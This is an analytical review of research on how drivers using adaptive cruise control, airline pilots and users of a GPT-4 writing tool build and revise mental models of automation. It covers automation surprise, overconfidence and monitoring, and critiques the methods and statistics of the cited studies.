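Individual differences are easier to see in a small study of writers. In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) followed 12 computer science researchers who each used a language model to write ten tweets in ten sessions over three weeks. Each was an opening tweet meant to interest the public in a technical topic. The system took users through seven steps, from everyday examples of the topic to a finished tweet. They could choose among its suggestions, edit them and change the instructions it gave the model at each step. The system ran on GPT-4 as it was in August and September 2023, so its particular weaknesses are out of date, but few studies follow the same users of a language model over repeated sessions.

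In interviews after the seventh and tenth sessions, the researchers asked users whether they fully understood the workflow and, if so, when they had reached that point. Eleven of the 12 named a session between the third and the sixth. The average was 4.27, or about 1.4 hours of use. The twelfth user never reached that point. He worked on theoretical computer science, and the workflow depended on everyday examples that his topics did not have, so he began adapting it to produce analogies instead.

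The average is close to the five drives in the ACC study, but this is probably a coincidence. The tasks have little in common, and the users were recalling when they felt they had understood the system, which doesn't show whether they had.

The users said they explored at first, and several went along with the system's suggestions. Later they said they could anticipate what the system would produce and decide which steps deserved their time. Ten settled on their own version of the workflow. The users' average rating of the system's usefulness rose from 5.47 to 6.32 out of 7. They also judged 86 per cent of their later tweets to be free of factual errors, bias and other risks, compared with 68 per cent of the earlier ones. The tweets may have improved, or some users may have checked them less carefully.

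Long and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the users' mental models had stayed much the same. They based this on a question after each session about how users would describe the system, to which users could give several answers:

| Description | Share of sessions before users felt familiar | Share of sessions after |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 93% | 86% |
| Content generator | 77% | 89% |
| Co-pilot | 40% | 46% |
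| Reference guide | 39% | 37% |
| Collaborator | 30% | 41% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. With 12 users, the study could easily have missed a modest change. The researchers also counted all ten sessions of the user who never became familiar as "before", so the comparison is not purely between earlier and later sessions.

A role label gives some indication of what a user thinks a system is for, and perhaps of how much initiative they expect from it, but almost none of how they think it works, what they expect it to do next or where they think it fails. A driver could call adaptive cruise control "an assistant" both before and after learning that it may miss a motorcycle, and the label would not reflect this most important change in the driver's mental model.

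The users' edits suggest that they learned how the system tended to fail. They changed its instructions at 89 of 720 opportunities. Some repeated the topic because the system tended to drift away from it over several steps. Others added a definition where the system seemed to lack knowledge, or asked for 20 suggestions instead of five because the first few were too limited. The wider definition of a mental model that Klein and his colleagues adopted includes such workarounds for known failures.

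So the labels probably missed a change that showed in the interviews and edits. But the study did not test whether users could anticipate the system's output, as they claimed, and people can feel that they predicted something once they have seen it. Researchers could measure this better by asking users before each step what the system was likely to produce and what might be wrong with it, then comparing their answers with the actual output over the ten sessions.

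## How surprises change the model, or fail to

Operators have little reason to revise their beliefs about a system that keeps doing what they expect. A surprise gives them a reason, but people often explain surprises away. A driver whose cruise control speeds up towards a motorcycle may conclude that the sensor misses motorcycles, decide that they pressed the wrong button, or soon forget about it.

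### Automation surprise and mode confusion

Much of the research on automation surprise concerns airliners, whose flight computers have many modes. According to Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, a surprise may come from an undetected sensor fault or from a display that shows the crew too little about the state of the aircraft. It may also come from a wrong or incomplete mental model, as Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in a 1995 work that is also a standard source for the idea of mode confusion.

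A Boeing 757 captain's February 2007 report to NASA, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), shows how easily mode confusion and a wrong mental model can look alike. After air traffic control cleared the aircraft for its approach, the first officer set an altitude of 6,100 feet and chose a descent mode called flight level change, which would not keep the aircraft from descending through altitude restrictions later in the approach. If an aircraft in this mode did descend through one, the pilot might be surprised for either of two reasons. Mode confusion would be the cause if the pilot thought that a different mode, one that observes the restrictions, was active. If the pilot knew which mode was active but believed that it observed the restrictions, the cause would be a wrong mental model.

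A pilot who is surprised because they didn't know the system's current state needs to check the display more often, while one who misunderstood a mode needs to learn what it does. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* treats inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the system's state as separate problems with separate remedies. Even pilots who know how the system works have to keep track of its current state.

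### From surprise to revision

Revising a mental model starts from an expectation. In the *Data-Frame Theory*, which Gary Klein put forward with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, a "frame" is the structure people use to explain events and decide what to look for next. It can be a story, a script or a map. People fit their observations into the frame and also change the frame to fit them. According to Phillips, a researcher at Klein's firm, the theory grew out of research on ambush operations and incidents in navigation, nursing and naval operations.

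Frames also define what counts as data, as *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* puts it, so they affect whether an operator notices a mismatch at all. A driver who thinks of the car as following the traffic will watch the gap ahead. If the vehicle in front pulls out, the driver has no particular reason to check whether the sensor has picked up the next vehicle.

Operators sometimes fail to notice a mismatch between their mental model and the automation until it becomes dangerous. For *Stepping over the Threshold* (2020), Novakazi, Orlovska and colleagues interviewed 12 drivers of Volvos with Pilot Assist, which adds steering to adaptive cruise control. When Pilot Assist goes into standby, the steering support stops, but the car still maintains its speed and its distance from the car ahead. A steering-wheel symbol changes from green to grey. All 12 said that drivers often miss this visual signal.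 One described looking up from the navigation screen to find the car between two lanes.

An operator who does notice a mismatch has to decide whether it was caused by their own error, unusual circumstances or the system itself, and these are not always easy to separate. One of the Volvo drivers said that ACC had been "out of control" for a couple of seconds, but also that they had tried and failed to override it.

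People are quick to suspect an error when a result contradicts what they believe. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) cites a study of chemistry undergraduates whose experiments gave correct results that conflicted with their expectations. Forty-five per cent of the students said the results were wrong, and almost half of those gave only a vague reason or none. In another study, people trying to discover a rule were told that any evidence against their hypothesis had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. They often rejected such evidence, apparently assuming that it was one of the errors. An operator who thinks of a system as slightly glitchy could dismiss evidence of a real limit in the same way.

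Chinn and Brewer identify seven responses to evidence that does not fit a theory. They drew on the history of science and on research with students, so applying the list to drivers is an extension. It might look like this after ACC fails to slow for a motorcycle:

| Response | What the driver might think | Change in the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Nothing much | None |
| Reject it | It was about to brake, and I got there first | None |
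| Exclude it | Traffic was heavy, and cruise control is for open roads | None |
| Leave it for later | Strange; I must ask the dealer | None yet |
| Reinterpret it | I must have touched the brake and put it in standby | None |
| Make a minor change | It slows for vehicles ahead, except motorcycles | An exception |
| Change the theory | It slows only for what its sensor picks out, which may not be everything I can see | A new account of how it works |

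Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and found broad support for it, though they had to add an eighth response.

A science teacher would count only the last row as a success, because a pupil who makes an exception keeps a theory that is wrong. But an operator's theory is often mostly right. ACC slows for most vehicles ahead, so adding "except motorcycles" improves the driver's theory and is enough to make the driver brake for them. However, unlike a new understanding of how the sensor works, the exception gives the driver no reason to be careful with anything else the car may miss.

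People are less likely to make the larger change when they have seen a lot of evidence for their current model. Chinn and Brewer found that students who had read many pieces of evidence for a theory of dinosaur extinction were less likely to give it up than students who had read only one. Months of uneventful driving presumably have a similar effect. People also hold on to a theory when they have no plausible replacement. Geologists knew about the matching coastlines and fossils but resisted the idea of drifting continents until plate tectonics offered a mechanism that could move them. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know how the car detects other vehicles may have no alternative to "it sees what I see."

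Knowledge can make people more or less likely to change their models after a surprise. People can use what they know to dismiss awkward evidence, and Chinn and Brewer point out that those who know less may change their minds more easily. But they also cite a study of electrical circuits in which people with better-developed models were more likely to change their beliefs, apparently because the others could not make the distinctions needed to interpret what they saw. Operators likewise need to know enough to recognise when something surprising has happened.

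### Why the classification matters more than the count

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on where an operator files a failure. Suppose that a driver estimates the system's reliability by counting, and starts with an even prior, meaning that they consider success and failure equally likely. A standard formula then gives the expected reliability as

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

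The driver has seen the car slow correctly for a vehicle ahead 50 times, and none of those vehicles was a motorcycle. Then it fails to slow for one. The figures are invented for illustration:

| How the driver files the failure | Expected reliability before | Expected reliability after |
|---|---|---|
| "My own mistake", so it does not count | 51/52 = 0.98 | 51/52 = 0.98 |
| "Driving", along with everything else | 51/52 = 0.98 | 51/53 = 0.96 |
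| "Motorcycles", a new class | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

A driver who counts the failure under "driving" has counted it correctly but learned almost nothing useful. They will still expect the car to slow for the next motorcycle 96 times in 100, and it would take 50 failures without another success to lower that expectation to 50 in 100. After a single failure, a driver who creates a separate class for motorcycles expects the car to miss the next one.

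Real drivers would probably carry over some of their general confidence in the system to a new class, rather than start from an even prior. If a driver treats that general record as worth two observations, expected reliability for motorcycles starts at 0.98 and falls to about 0.65 after the failure, still a far larger drop than from 0.98 to 0.96.

The new class also has to be about the right size. A driver who files the event under "motorcycles at dusk on that one slip road" will still trust the car with every other motorcycle, while one who files it under "anything that isn't a car" will brake for lorries that the system handles well. A single failure fits narrow and broad classes alike, so the driver cannot choose between them by counting and needs some idea of the cause.

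Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, describes a hypothetical driver who misunderstands when their car can steer itself. The car does so where it detects lane markings, and the driver concludes that clear markings are all it needs. They then use the system on winding country roads, where the markings are clear but the bends are too sharp for it.

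### Fifteen pilots and a new airliner

Airline pilots get plenty of practice in working out why a system did something. According to UC San Diego's *Project Summary*, which describes research led by the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, it is widely believed that pilots learn much of what they know about automated flight on ordinary passenger flights. Early in that research, Hutchins (1999) wrote that pilots appear to cope with the automation's complexity by using simplified models of what the system is doing, and that nobody had systematically studied what they knew.

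In *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, Hutchins (2007) interviewed pilots who were moving to the Airbus A320 from older types such as the DC-8 and the Boeing 737. He interviewed 15 in their first days of training, 14 in their first months of passenger flying, 13 after about a year and seven after about 18 months. In the later interviews, the pilots recalled their last flight at the controls. For about half of the interviews, researchers also observed from the cockpit's spare seat.

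The A320 has selected modes, in which the pilot sets targets such as altitude directly, and managed modes, in which the flight computer works out the targets from the programmed route. The managed descent mode is especially hard to picture. The computer calculates a path that meets the route's altitude restrictions and keeps the aircraft at the planned speeds with the engines at idle, so a pilot has to think about path, thrust and speed together to predict the descent.

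Hutchins used the interviews, 336,000 words in all, to track 22 terms related to automated flight. He measured how often pilots used each term, taking frequency as a sign of how prominent the idea was in their thinking. He also measured how similarly they used each pair of terms. If **a** and **b** list how often each word in the interviews occurs together with the first and second term, the similarity is the cosine

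cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score for two terms is 1 when they occur with the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they occur with no words in common. A change in these scores between interviews suggests that pilots are connecting the ideas differently.

After a year, the pilots still talked more about the selected modes than the managed ones. The same was true after 18 months, although terms for the managed modes were becoming more common. Hutchins concluded that pilots master the selected modes first and that they had not fully grasped managed descent even after 18 months. Most of the conceptual problems in the interviews also concerned managed descent.

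Word counts measure understanding only indirectly. Pilots may talk more about the selected modes because they use them more, and may have little to say about a mode they understand perfectly. Only seven pilots remained at the end, so the last change could partly reflect who stayed. But the interviews and the counts both indicate that the same mode caused trouble. The research team helped redesign the computer-based lesson on managed descent to improve pilots' understanding, which suggests that they did not expect flying alone to be enough.

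### Five surprises for airline pilots to explain

Mauro and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They gave airline pilots written descriptions of events in which the automation worked properly but surprised the crew, and asked for as many explanations as the pilots could think of. Of the 202 pilots who took part, 178 gave usable answers. The questionnaire had two versions, each covering three of the five events.

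| Event | Why it happened | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft turned to join the radio beam that leads to the runway but flew through it | It approached too fast or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| The pilot set a lower altitude during a climb, but the climb continued | The system had begun to capture the earlier altitude and no longer responded to new settings | 49% |
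| The pilot commanded a turn just after takeoff, but the aircraft flew straight on | The system does not release the takeoff track until the aircraft reaches a certain altitude | 48% |
| The pilot entered a new runway correctly, but the aircraft kept its old heading | The change left a gap in the flight plan, which the computer did not resolve | 29% |
| The pilot programmed a descent correctly, but the aircraft missed the altitude restrictions | The computer's calculations, which depend on position, speed and altitude, are hidden from the pilot | 21% |

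The abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 per cent, but these figures match the numbers of pilots in the results table (19 of 89 and 86 of 178), so this report uses the percentages above.

Experience did not predict who could explain the events. The captains had flown 10,854 hours on average and the first officers 2,418, mostly in automated aircraft, but rank, hours and the source of a pilot's training made no significant difference. Pilots who reported more experience with automation gave slightly worse answers, though this could easily be chance. Captains nevertheless rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, a separate survey of Boeing 757 and 767 pilots by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, found that pilots also felt more comfortable with automation as their experience of it increased.

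Pilots who considered the flight management system predictable gave better explanations. Those who considered the system both complex and predictable gave the best explanations of the missed descent. The most likely reason is that pilots who understand the rules find the system predictable, although a general belief that the system follows rules could also encourage pilots to look for them.

The pilots may still have learned something from surprises, despite these results. The study compared different pilots at one time rather than following the same pilots as they gained experience. Some pilots also had to explain events that might not apply to the aircraft they were flying. The scoring did not reward a fix given without an explanation, so a captain who had learned to ask for the descent earlier, but not why that helps, would have scored badly. Such workarounds are part of a mental model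 too, so the experienced pilots may have known more of practical value than their scores reflected.

Still, thousands of hours had apparently not taught many of them why the system behaves as it does. More recently, Lutat (2024), a pilot and instructor, wrote in an opinion column, *Don't Let the Autoflight Bring You Down*, that reports to NASA show many pilots still trying to figure out the automation during flight.

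### What the Volvo drivers learned

Novakazi and colleagues take a more hopeful view of surprises. Before the interviews, they had recorded the use of ACC and Pilot Assist in 132 cars for seven months in 2018. Most drivers settled on a level of use and kept to it. They inferred that a driver's mental model stops developing once it seems good enough, and then changes only when events challenge it. They think drivers need some bad experiences to understand a system's limits.

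The interviews partly fit this idea. Several drivers said the car had accelerated unexpectedly or stopped steering. Some now used the systems only where a failure would do little harm, such as on a straight road, or had decided not to use them in complicated traffic. They seem to have put the situations in which the system had failed into a separate class, as the arithmetic implies they should.

Other drivers reacted to surprises by giving up on the system. One said it had not acted as expected, so they had to be ready to step in all the time and eventually stopped using it. Giving up protects drivers from the system's limits but also prevents them from learning exactly what those limits are. Novakazi and colleagues therefore recommend a guided introduction that helps drivers get past early bad experiences.

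The study is weaker evidence that surprises improve understanding than its conclusions suggest. The researchers did not test what drivers knew before and after a surprise. Steady use does not prove that a driver's mental model stayed the same, because a driver can use adaptive cruise control (ACC) just as often after learning to brake for motorcycles. All 12 interviewees worked for Volvo, although none had helped develop the systems.

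Novakazi's later paper combines this study with an international survey and two road studies in which 36 new users rode in cars that only appeared to drive themselves. She again concludes that a driver's mental model stays the same until new information arrives, and that an unfamiliar situation may prompt the driver to revise it. The second conclusion is tentative because the evidence is mainly what drivers said and did during use. She also found that information about the system's status can mislead drivers when it conflicts with how they think the system is performing.

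### Causes that operators can see

The pilots and the drivers may differ less than they appear to, because drivers can often see what caused a surprise. A driver whose car speeds up towards a motorcycle sees the motorcycle and feels the acceleration at the same moment, so an obvious guess is that the car mishandles motorcycles in general. When an airliner misses an altitude restriction, the cause is in a calculation that the pilot cannot inspect.

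Mauro and colleagues' results support this explanation. Pilots did best on the missed radio beam, where an aircraft under manual control would overshoot for the same reasons. They did worse on the takeoff and altitude events, which have no equivalent in manual flying, and worst on the two that depended on hidden data in the flight computer. But those two events were also the most complex, so the study cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effect of hidden data.

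Repeated surprises help operators correct their model only if the same circumstances keep producing the same result. A commuter may pass the same faded lane markings every day and see the steering drop out each time. The runway change gives less consistent results. It works if the pilot makes it before a point that both approaches share, but may fail after that point. A pilot who does not know this will see the same action succeed on one day and fail on another, and each success makes it easier to dismiss the failure as a glitch.

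Operators also need feedback on whether they found the right cause, but intervening can prevent them from getting it. A pilot who takes over when the aircraft misses a turn, or a driver who brakes for a motorcycle, has good reason not to wait, but does not find out what the system would have done a moment later. The driver cannot rule out that the car was about to brake, and the next event may not resolve this uncertainty either.

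Causes can be hidden from drivers too. The BMW employees in Forster and colleagues' study were slow to learn that Level 3 depended on the car's position in its lane, because nothing they saw indicated this. Some of the Volvo drivers gave up on Pilot Assist because it seemed to behave differently in similar situations. It is therefore probably more useful to distinguish surprises by whether operators can see the cause than by the operators' occupation.

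Training can explain the cause of a surprise when experience does not reveal it. Mauro and colleagues argue that pilots do not need to know the engineering but should know, for each mode, what the system controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. A pilot with this knowledge could at least ask which data the computer was using when the descent went wrong. Researchers could test whether such knowledge helps pilots learn from surprises by showing them a series of surprises, revealing the computer's data to only half of the group after each one, and then asking everyone to predict a new case.

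## Why rarely met limits stay unknown while confidence grows

A surprise can correct an operator's mental model only if it happens, and many limits seldom show themselves. Suppose that a driver's adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails to detect a motorcycle, in a way the driver would notice, once in 500 drives on average. The chance of completing one drive without seeing this is 499/500, or 0.998, so the chance of completing 200 such drives is

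0.998^200 ≈ 0.67

A commuter who drives to work and back makes 200 drives in about five months. About 67 per cent of drivers would not have seen the limit by then, and 37 per cent would still not have seen it after 500 drives.

This calculation assumes that every driver is equally likely to meet the limit, which is optimistic. If half of them meet it once in 250 drives and the other half never do, because no motorcycles use their road, the average is still once in 500. But 72 per cent of drivers would now reach 200 drives without seeing it.

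Cars also have more than one limit. If a system has ten unrelated limits, each of which appears once in 500 drives, 98 per cent of drivers will have seen at least one after 200 drives, but the average driver will have seen only about three. Most drivers could truthfully say that experience had taught them something about the system's limits, even though they still didn't know most of them.

### Six months with a new car

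Carney and colleagues recruited 39 drivers aged 25 to 65 who had bought their first car with ACC within the previous six weeks. Over six months, the drivers took the same test of understanding six times. Each week they also reported how far they had driven with ACC and whether the car had done anything they did not understand. The analysis covers 37 drivers, because the other two kept failing to send in these reports.

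| Week | Questions on function | Questions on limits | Whole test | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% |

The drivers knew what ACC does from the start, so their scores on function had little room to improve. Their scores on limits rose by 8.4 percentage points, but the evidence for a real improvement is inconclusive (p = 0.07). If nothing had really changed, a change at least this large would still occur about 7 times in 100. The evidence for improvement on the whole test is also inconclusive (p = 0.08). The evidence that confidence rose is much stronger (p < 0.001).

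The drivers kept growing more confident in their answers after their scores on limits had nearly stopped improving. Most of the gain on limits came in the first four weeks. Between weeks 4 and 24, the score on limits rose by only 1.4 points, while confidence rose by another 4.7.

The test itself may explain some of this. People who answer the same questions six times get used to them, which could raise their confidence even without any driving. The questions could also have prompted some owners to look up the limits, in which case driving alone taught them even less than the scores suggest. Carney and colleagues had no comparison group of owners who took the test only at the beginning and the end. They also report confidence for the test as a whole, so the drivers may have become more confident mainly about functions, which they did understand.

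### Drivers who were confident and wrong

Averages cannot show whether the confident drivers were the ones who knew the answers. Carney and colleagues therefore used a clustering method, which groups people with similar results, on the drivers' scores and confidence in the final test. It produced four groups:

| Group | Drivers | Score at week 24 | Change since week 1 | Confidence at week 24 | Change since week 1 |
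|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| Strong model, less confident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
| Weak model, confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
| Weak model, less confident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

The 12 drivers with weak models and high confidence are the most worrying. After six months they were almost as sure of their answers as the best-informed group, who scored 23.5 points higher. Their average confidence was between "moderate" and "high" on the test's four-point scale. They were the largest of the four groups, with almost a third of the drivers, although AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation whose foundation sponsored the study, described them as a "small, overconfident group". AAA also said they wrongly believed that time behind the wheel had made them experts, but this is its interpretation,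 because the researchers asked only how sure drivers were of each answer.

Carney and colleagues grouped drivers by their final results, and part of the difference between the groups' changes since week 1 comes from this method. Even if no driver learned or forgot anything and scores only varied a little from test to test, drivers who happened to do well on the last test would land in a "strong" group and seem to have improved, while those who happened to do badly would land in a "weak" group and seem to have got worse. The same applies to confidence. Grouping drivers by their week 16 results, and then measuring the change between weeks 1 and 24, would remove the part that comes from luck on the final test.

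This objection applies less to the gap between confidence and accuracy at week 24, though luck on the day could exaggerate that gap too. Lenneman and colleagues (2020), whose study Carney's team used as a model, also found a group with poor understanding and high confidence, which they called "misinformed".

These drivers would not have been easy to spot at the start either. Subtracting the changes from the final figures gives the 12 an average starting score of 70.6 per cent and confidence of 71.3 per cent. The eight who ended up well informed but less confident started with a lower score, 62.5 per cent, and almost the same confidence, 72.2 per cent. Carney and colleagues do not know why some drivers improved and others did not.

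### Why uneventful driving feels like evidence

One reason that quiet drives raise confidence is that they really are evidence that the system works. The trouble is that they are much better evidence about common problems than about rare ones. Imagine a driver who thinks it equally likely that ACC has no problem with motorcycles and that it has the limit described above, which appears once in 500 drives. After 200 drives without incident, the driver should put the chance that there is no problem at

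1 / (1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.60

This is only slightly higher than the 50 per cent the driver began with. If the suspected fault would appear once in 20 drives, the same 200 drives would raise the figure above 99.99 per cent. But nothing about the drives shows the driver that they are almost conclusive evidence about the more frequent fault and say very little about the rarer one.

Drivers also get constant, accurate feedback on the parts of the system they understand. Someone who sets the speed, changes the gap and cancels ACC several times a week sees it respond as expected each time. They are right to conclude that they know how to operate it, but could easily assume that they also know when it will fail. Carney and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that drivers' knowledge of functions was high throughout. The drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' ten-drive study,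 who forgot limits they had read about but never encountered, would have had the same reassuring feedback.

A larger survey suggests that owners tend to believe their system can cope. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), in *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, questioned 102 owners of cars with ACC or lane keeping assistance, which helps steer the car within its lane, and 262 people who had never used either. Respondents answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to 51 items about ACC and rated their confidence in each answer. The scoring gave more credit for confident right answers and deducted more for confident wrong ones. Owners scored 55.7 per cent on average and non-owners 53.3 per cent. Answering "I don't know" to every item would score 50 per cent.

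DeGuzman and Donmez then separated sensitivity from response bias, which an ordinary test score combines. Sensitivity is how well people can tell what the system can do from what it cannot, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Response bias is a tendency to say that the system can do something whether or not it can. For ACC, owners had a sensitivity of 0.62 and non-owners 0.59, which is not a significant difference. But owners tended to say that the system could do things, while non-owners tended to say that it couldn't, and this difference was significant (p = 0.002). A typical owner would therefore be more likely than a typical non-owner to answer an unfamiliar question about motorcycles by guessing that the car will brake.

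Owning the car may not have caused this bias. People who think highly of driving aids are presumably more likely to buy them, and the survey did not follow anyone over time. In an earlier analysis of part of the same data, DeGuzman and Donmez found that trial and error was the only way of learning associated with a better understanding of ACC. Experience does seem to improve some drivers' understanding, as it did in Carney and colleagues' study, but many still have mistaken beliefs.

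Those beliefs were mostly too favourable. For both systems, owners and non-owners answered wrongly 39 to 45 per cent of the questions where a mistake meant overestimating the system, compared with less than 25 per cent of those where a mistake meant underestimating it. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7. DeGuzman and Donmez suggest that owners forget limits they rarely meet. They cite a survey of Tesla Autopilot users in which 62 per cent had experienced some unexpected behaviour but only 14 per cent had experienced it more than once.

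Some owners cannot learn from using ACC because they do not know they have it. *Do I have it?* describes a survey of 1,487 US owners whose cars came with ACC as standard. They were generally confident about what their car had, but 17.1 per cent wrongly believed it did not have ACC. Surveys of people who say they own the system leave these drivers out.

### Experienced users when the system fails

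In the final simulator session of Carney and colleagues' study, test scores predicted drivers' response times only when the researchers combined the 27 owners with the trained and untrained groups from their earlier experiment. The wider range of scores made a real relationship easier to detect, but the result is weak evidence about differences among owners.

The comparison between the groups is more informative about what six months of use is worth. The owners' test scores were higher than those of the untrained group but lower than those of the trained group. Their reactions depended on the event:

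- When the car ahead drifted towards the shoulder and ACC lost track of it, the owners responded about as fast as the trained drivers and faster than the untrained ones.
- When a slow motorcycle appeared, the trained drivers responded faster than the owners (p = 0.02).
- At the roadworks, the owners' response times did not differ significantly from those of either group.

After months of driving, owners therefore knew less than other drivers did after a short but thorough introduction, and they were slower in at least one dangerous situation. But the owners drove the simulator only at the end of the study, so nobody knows whether they had become faster over the six months. There were also too few owners to compare the four groups, so it is unclear whether the confident drivers with weak models would brake later than the rest.

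In the doctoral thesis *Driver's behavioural adaptation to the use of Advanced Cruise Control (ACC)*, Bianchi Piccinini (2014) compared 13 experienced ACC users with 13 drivers who had never used it. The two groups were matched on age, driving experience, driving style and attitude to risk. Everyone drove a simulated 46 km stretch of Portuguese motorway twice, once with ACC and once without, and both times came upon a vehicle that had stopped in their lane. ACC did not react to stationary vehicles, and everyone had read a summary of its main limits before the drive with ACC.

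The experienced users came closer to the stopped vehicle than the other drivers did. The difference was significant (p = 0.014) on the usual measure of danger, the time left before a collision if neither vehicle changes speed. The users also came closer when they drove without ACC, so misplaced faith in ACC doesn't readily explain the difference. People who buy cars with ACC may leave less room in general, despite the matching, or long use of ACC may have changed how these users drove without it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

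Both groups came somewhat closer with ACC on than with it off, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, the 2015 article on the same experiment, nevertheless reports that driving with ACC increased the risk of collision for both groups. The article may use a different analysis, but the figures in the thesis do not justify such a firm conclusion.

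As a group, the users knew about this limit. Both before and after the drive, they disagreed more strongly than the non-users with the false statement that ACC reacts to stationary objects. Yet the article reports a strong correlation between what users believed about ACC in this situation and how much room they left. This most likely means that the users most convinced the car would react came closest. If so, a group that is better informed on average can still contain people whose mistaken belief puts them in danger, though 13 users are too few to establish this.

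Bianchi Piccinini also lent an instrumented Volvo to nine experienced ACC users and gave them a questionnaire about the system. At least five of the nine had already driven more than 1,000 km with ACC. Only one driver knew that it cannot always detect a car that cuts in ahead, and three of the six who answered a question about weather were sure that it works in all conditions. The sample is tiny, but cars cut in all the time, so rarity cannot be the only reason that limits stay unknown. Drivers who brake whenever a car cuts in never find out what ACC would have done.

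### Trust without understanding in newer systems

Newer driving aids give drivers more to misunderstand. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, surveyed 287 Chinese owners of cars with ACC, lane centring (which keeps the car in the middle of its lane) and additional functions such as automatic lane changes. The owners rated their agreement with 49 statements on a scale of 1 to 6, and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from the correct end of the scale. An owner who answered perfectly would score 100, and one who leaned only slightly towards the right answer every time would score 60.

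The average score was 60.4. Owners scored highest on what ACC does (68.4) and lowest on lane centring (56.2) and the newer functions (56.0). Their average on limits was 62.2, but individual scores ranged from 15.4 to 92.3.

Like Carney and colleagues, Huang and colleagues sorted drivers into four groups, but they used only knowledge, not confidence. Only 27 drivers (9 per cent) knew both ACC and lane centring well, and they scored lowest of the four groups on the newer functions. Drivers' comfort with the familiar parts of a system is therefore a poor guide to how well they understand the additions.

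Huang and colleagues also asked how much drivers trusted the system, which differs from confidence in one's own understanding of it. Among drivers with weak knowledge, those with over a year's experience rated their trust 0.9 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those with less than a month's. The best-informed group showed a similar difference of 1.1 points. Among drivers with over a year's experience, trust did not differ significantly between the four groups. The researchers conclude that growing trust may not come from growing knowledge.

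DeGuzman and Donmez found something similar in North America. Among people who had never used ACC, those who knew more about it trusted it less, but knowledge and trust were unrelated among owners. This is plausibly because people without experience have only their knowledge to go on, while owners judge the system by how it has performed for them, and for most it has performed well.

However, both surveys compared different people at one time, and drivers who lost faith in their system and stopped using it may be missing from the experienced groups. The Chinese survey had only 23 drivers with less than a month's experience, spread over four groups, so its figures for new users are unreliable. More than nine in ten of its respondents were men, and their average age was 30.

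More encouragingly, drivers in Huang and colleagues' survey who rated themselves as more familiar with driving aids tended to know more. With each extra point on a ten-point scale, the odds of being in the group with good rather than weak knowledge of ACC and its limits were 5.5 times as high. The researchers suggest that a single question might be enough for a rough estimate of a driver's knowledge.

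Such a question could help rank drivers without showing whether any of them know enough. Drivers in the survey rated their familiarity at 8.2 out of 10 on average, despite the modest scores. The rating also covered how easily drivers learn new aids and how early they adopt them, so it reflected more than their judgement of their own understanding. In Carney and colleagues' study, confidence would have been a poor guide to who needed more instruction. Picking the less confident drivers would have included eight who already knew ACC well and left out the 12 who were confident but often wrong.

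## How reliance and monitoring change as operators grow familiar

Mistaken confidence in adaptive cruise control (ACC) is dangerous when it changes a driver's behavior, for example by making them watch the road less. Operators tend to check a system as often as they think it needs checking. But they also find out whether the system works by checking it, so their current beliefs affect what they can learn later.

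### When checking stops, so does learning

Suppose that an office worker uses a tool that copies figures from invoices. Checking an invoice takes one minute, and an error that gets through costs 20 minutes to put right. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* > *c*/*L*

where *p* is the chance of an error, *c* the cost of a check and *L* the cost of an error that gets through. Here *c*/*L* is 1/20, or 5 per cent.

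The tool really makes errors in 10 per cent of invoices, so the worker should check them all. But the worker has to estimate *p* from experience, and does so like the driver who counted failures to slow for a motorcycle, starting from an even prior:

(errors found + 1) / (invoices checked + 2)

After 19 invoices without an error, the worker estimates the error rate at 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and stops checking. One invoice in ten is actually wrong, so the chance of such a run is 0.9^19, or about 14 per cent. About one worker in seven would therefore stop at this point, and a few others would stop later after a longer lucky run. These workers would no longer see the errors that could correct their estimate.

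The opposite loop begins when the first invoice happens to contain an error, which raises the worker's estimate of the error rate to 2/3. The worker may then go back to typing and never see that the tool gets nine invoices in ten right. Some of the Volvo drivers who gave up on Pilot Assist after a few surprises may have been in this position.

Checking too much, by contrast, tends to correct itself, because every check adds to the evidence that would justify checking less. Real operators are seldom as cut off from evidence as these office workers, since some errors come to light later and few people stop checking completely. An inattentive driver will usually notice a serious failure but miss a harmless one, such as when ACC doesn't detect a motorcycle that then changes lanes in time. The driver therefore loses a chance to learn about the system's limits without harm.

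Complacency here means checking less than the likelihood and severity of a failure justify. Selective monitoring means checking less where failures are unlikely or minor but continuing to check where they are likely or serious. Because operators check less in both cases, researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting checks alone.

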